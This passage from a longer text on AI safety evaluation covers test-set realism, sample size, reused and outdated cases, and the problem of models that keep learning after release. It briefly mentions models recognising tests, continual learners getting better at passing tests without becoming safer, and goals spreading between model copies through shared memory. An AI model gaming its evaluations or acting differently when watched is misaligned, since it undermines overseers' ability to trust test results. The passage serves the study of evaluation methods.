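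Difficult cases can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared two ways of forecasting how a new model's misbehaviour would differ from its predecessor's. Among 13 categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by more than half, a simulation of normal use correctly predicted the direction of change in 12, and a set of challenging prompts did so in 7. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. A test set meant to predict error rates should therefore resemble real traffic, though finding rare failures may still require difficult examples.

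The test also needs enough cases. With 100 harmless cases, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate will flag one on average and a filter with a 2% rate will flag two, which is too small a difference to distinguish them reliably.

Reusing the cases also makes them less informative. If 100 challengers all guessed at random on 100 yes/no cases, the best would probably get about 62 right. Even the cautious estimate for that challenger would be about 0.54, because the formula doesn't correct for picking the luckiest of many. Iacob and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by basing the final results on a separate set of cases that the search never used.

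The cases can also become outdated. A comment that was harmless when annotators labelled it may contain a word that has since become a code word, and a collection of fake images from 2023 is a poor test of how well a detector performs on newer ones. If the boiler moved to La Paz, the correct verdicts for all four baths would stay the same, but the owners would need to add a bath between 80°C and the local boiling point of 88°C to check that the rule acts in time.

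New cases need answers, and the component is a poor source of them. If a filter labels new messages and then trains on its own confident labels, an early mistake can become part of the standard. People can label a sample instead, though this takes time and their judgements may change. Keeping the old cases alongside the new ones helps show whether the component or the standard has changed.

### Systems that learn while in use

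All these methods assume that the system stays the same for a while after each test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what happens if it doesn't. Developers usually train a language model, freeze it, test it and release it. A model that kept learning from its users would gradually become different from the one that passed the tests.

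For example, a coding assistant might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have legitimate reasons, and so refuse less and less often. This could happen without an attacker or a careless developer. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that the leading models were not yet learning this way on a large scale.

Today's developers also apply safety measures last, so that no later training can undo them. The 2026 forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that learning after release removes this advantage. It adds that goals could spread between copies of a model through shared memories.

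The test schedule would have to change as well. The Red Queen system spaces its checkpoints increasingly far apart to save computing time. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes at 8,192, so the evaluator cannot change during the final third of the run. This is reasonable in a search that freezes each agent's code. But if a deployed system kept learning at a steady rate on this schedule, the longest gaps between tests would come when it had changed most from the version its developers first checked.

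The Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a system may drift and retesting it when it exceeds that limit. The owners would then need a measure of drift that reflects the danger. For a probe, a limit on rotation could cause needless retests, because Tsatsos measured rotations that were harmless, and a limit on AUC would miss the surges in false positives that Shire and Kim found.

Testing more often isn't a complete answer either. A system that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests, and may become better at passing them without becoming safer. Developers could prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it, as long as they never trained the original on the results.

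There may also be too many versions to test. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues that testers should follow how a system's behaviour develops over time, because tests of the released version can't reveal what it will become. If a service has a million users and each user's copy learns separately, its developers can test only a sample. If 1% of the copies have become unsafe and the developers test 100 at random, they have a 37% chance of missing all 10,000 unsafe copies.
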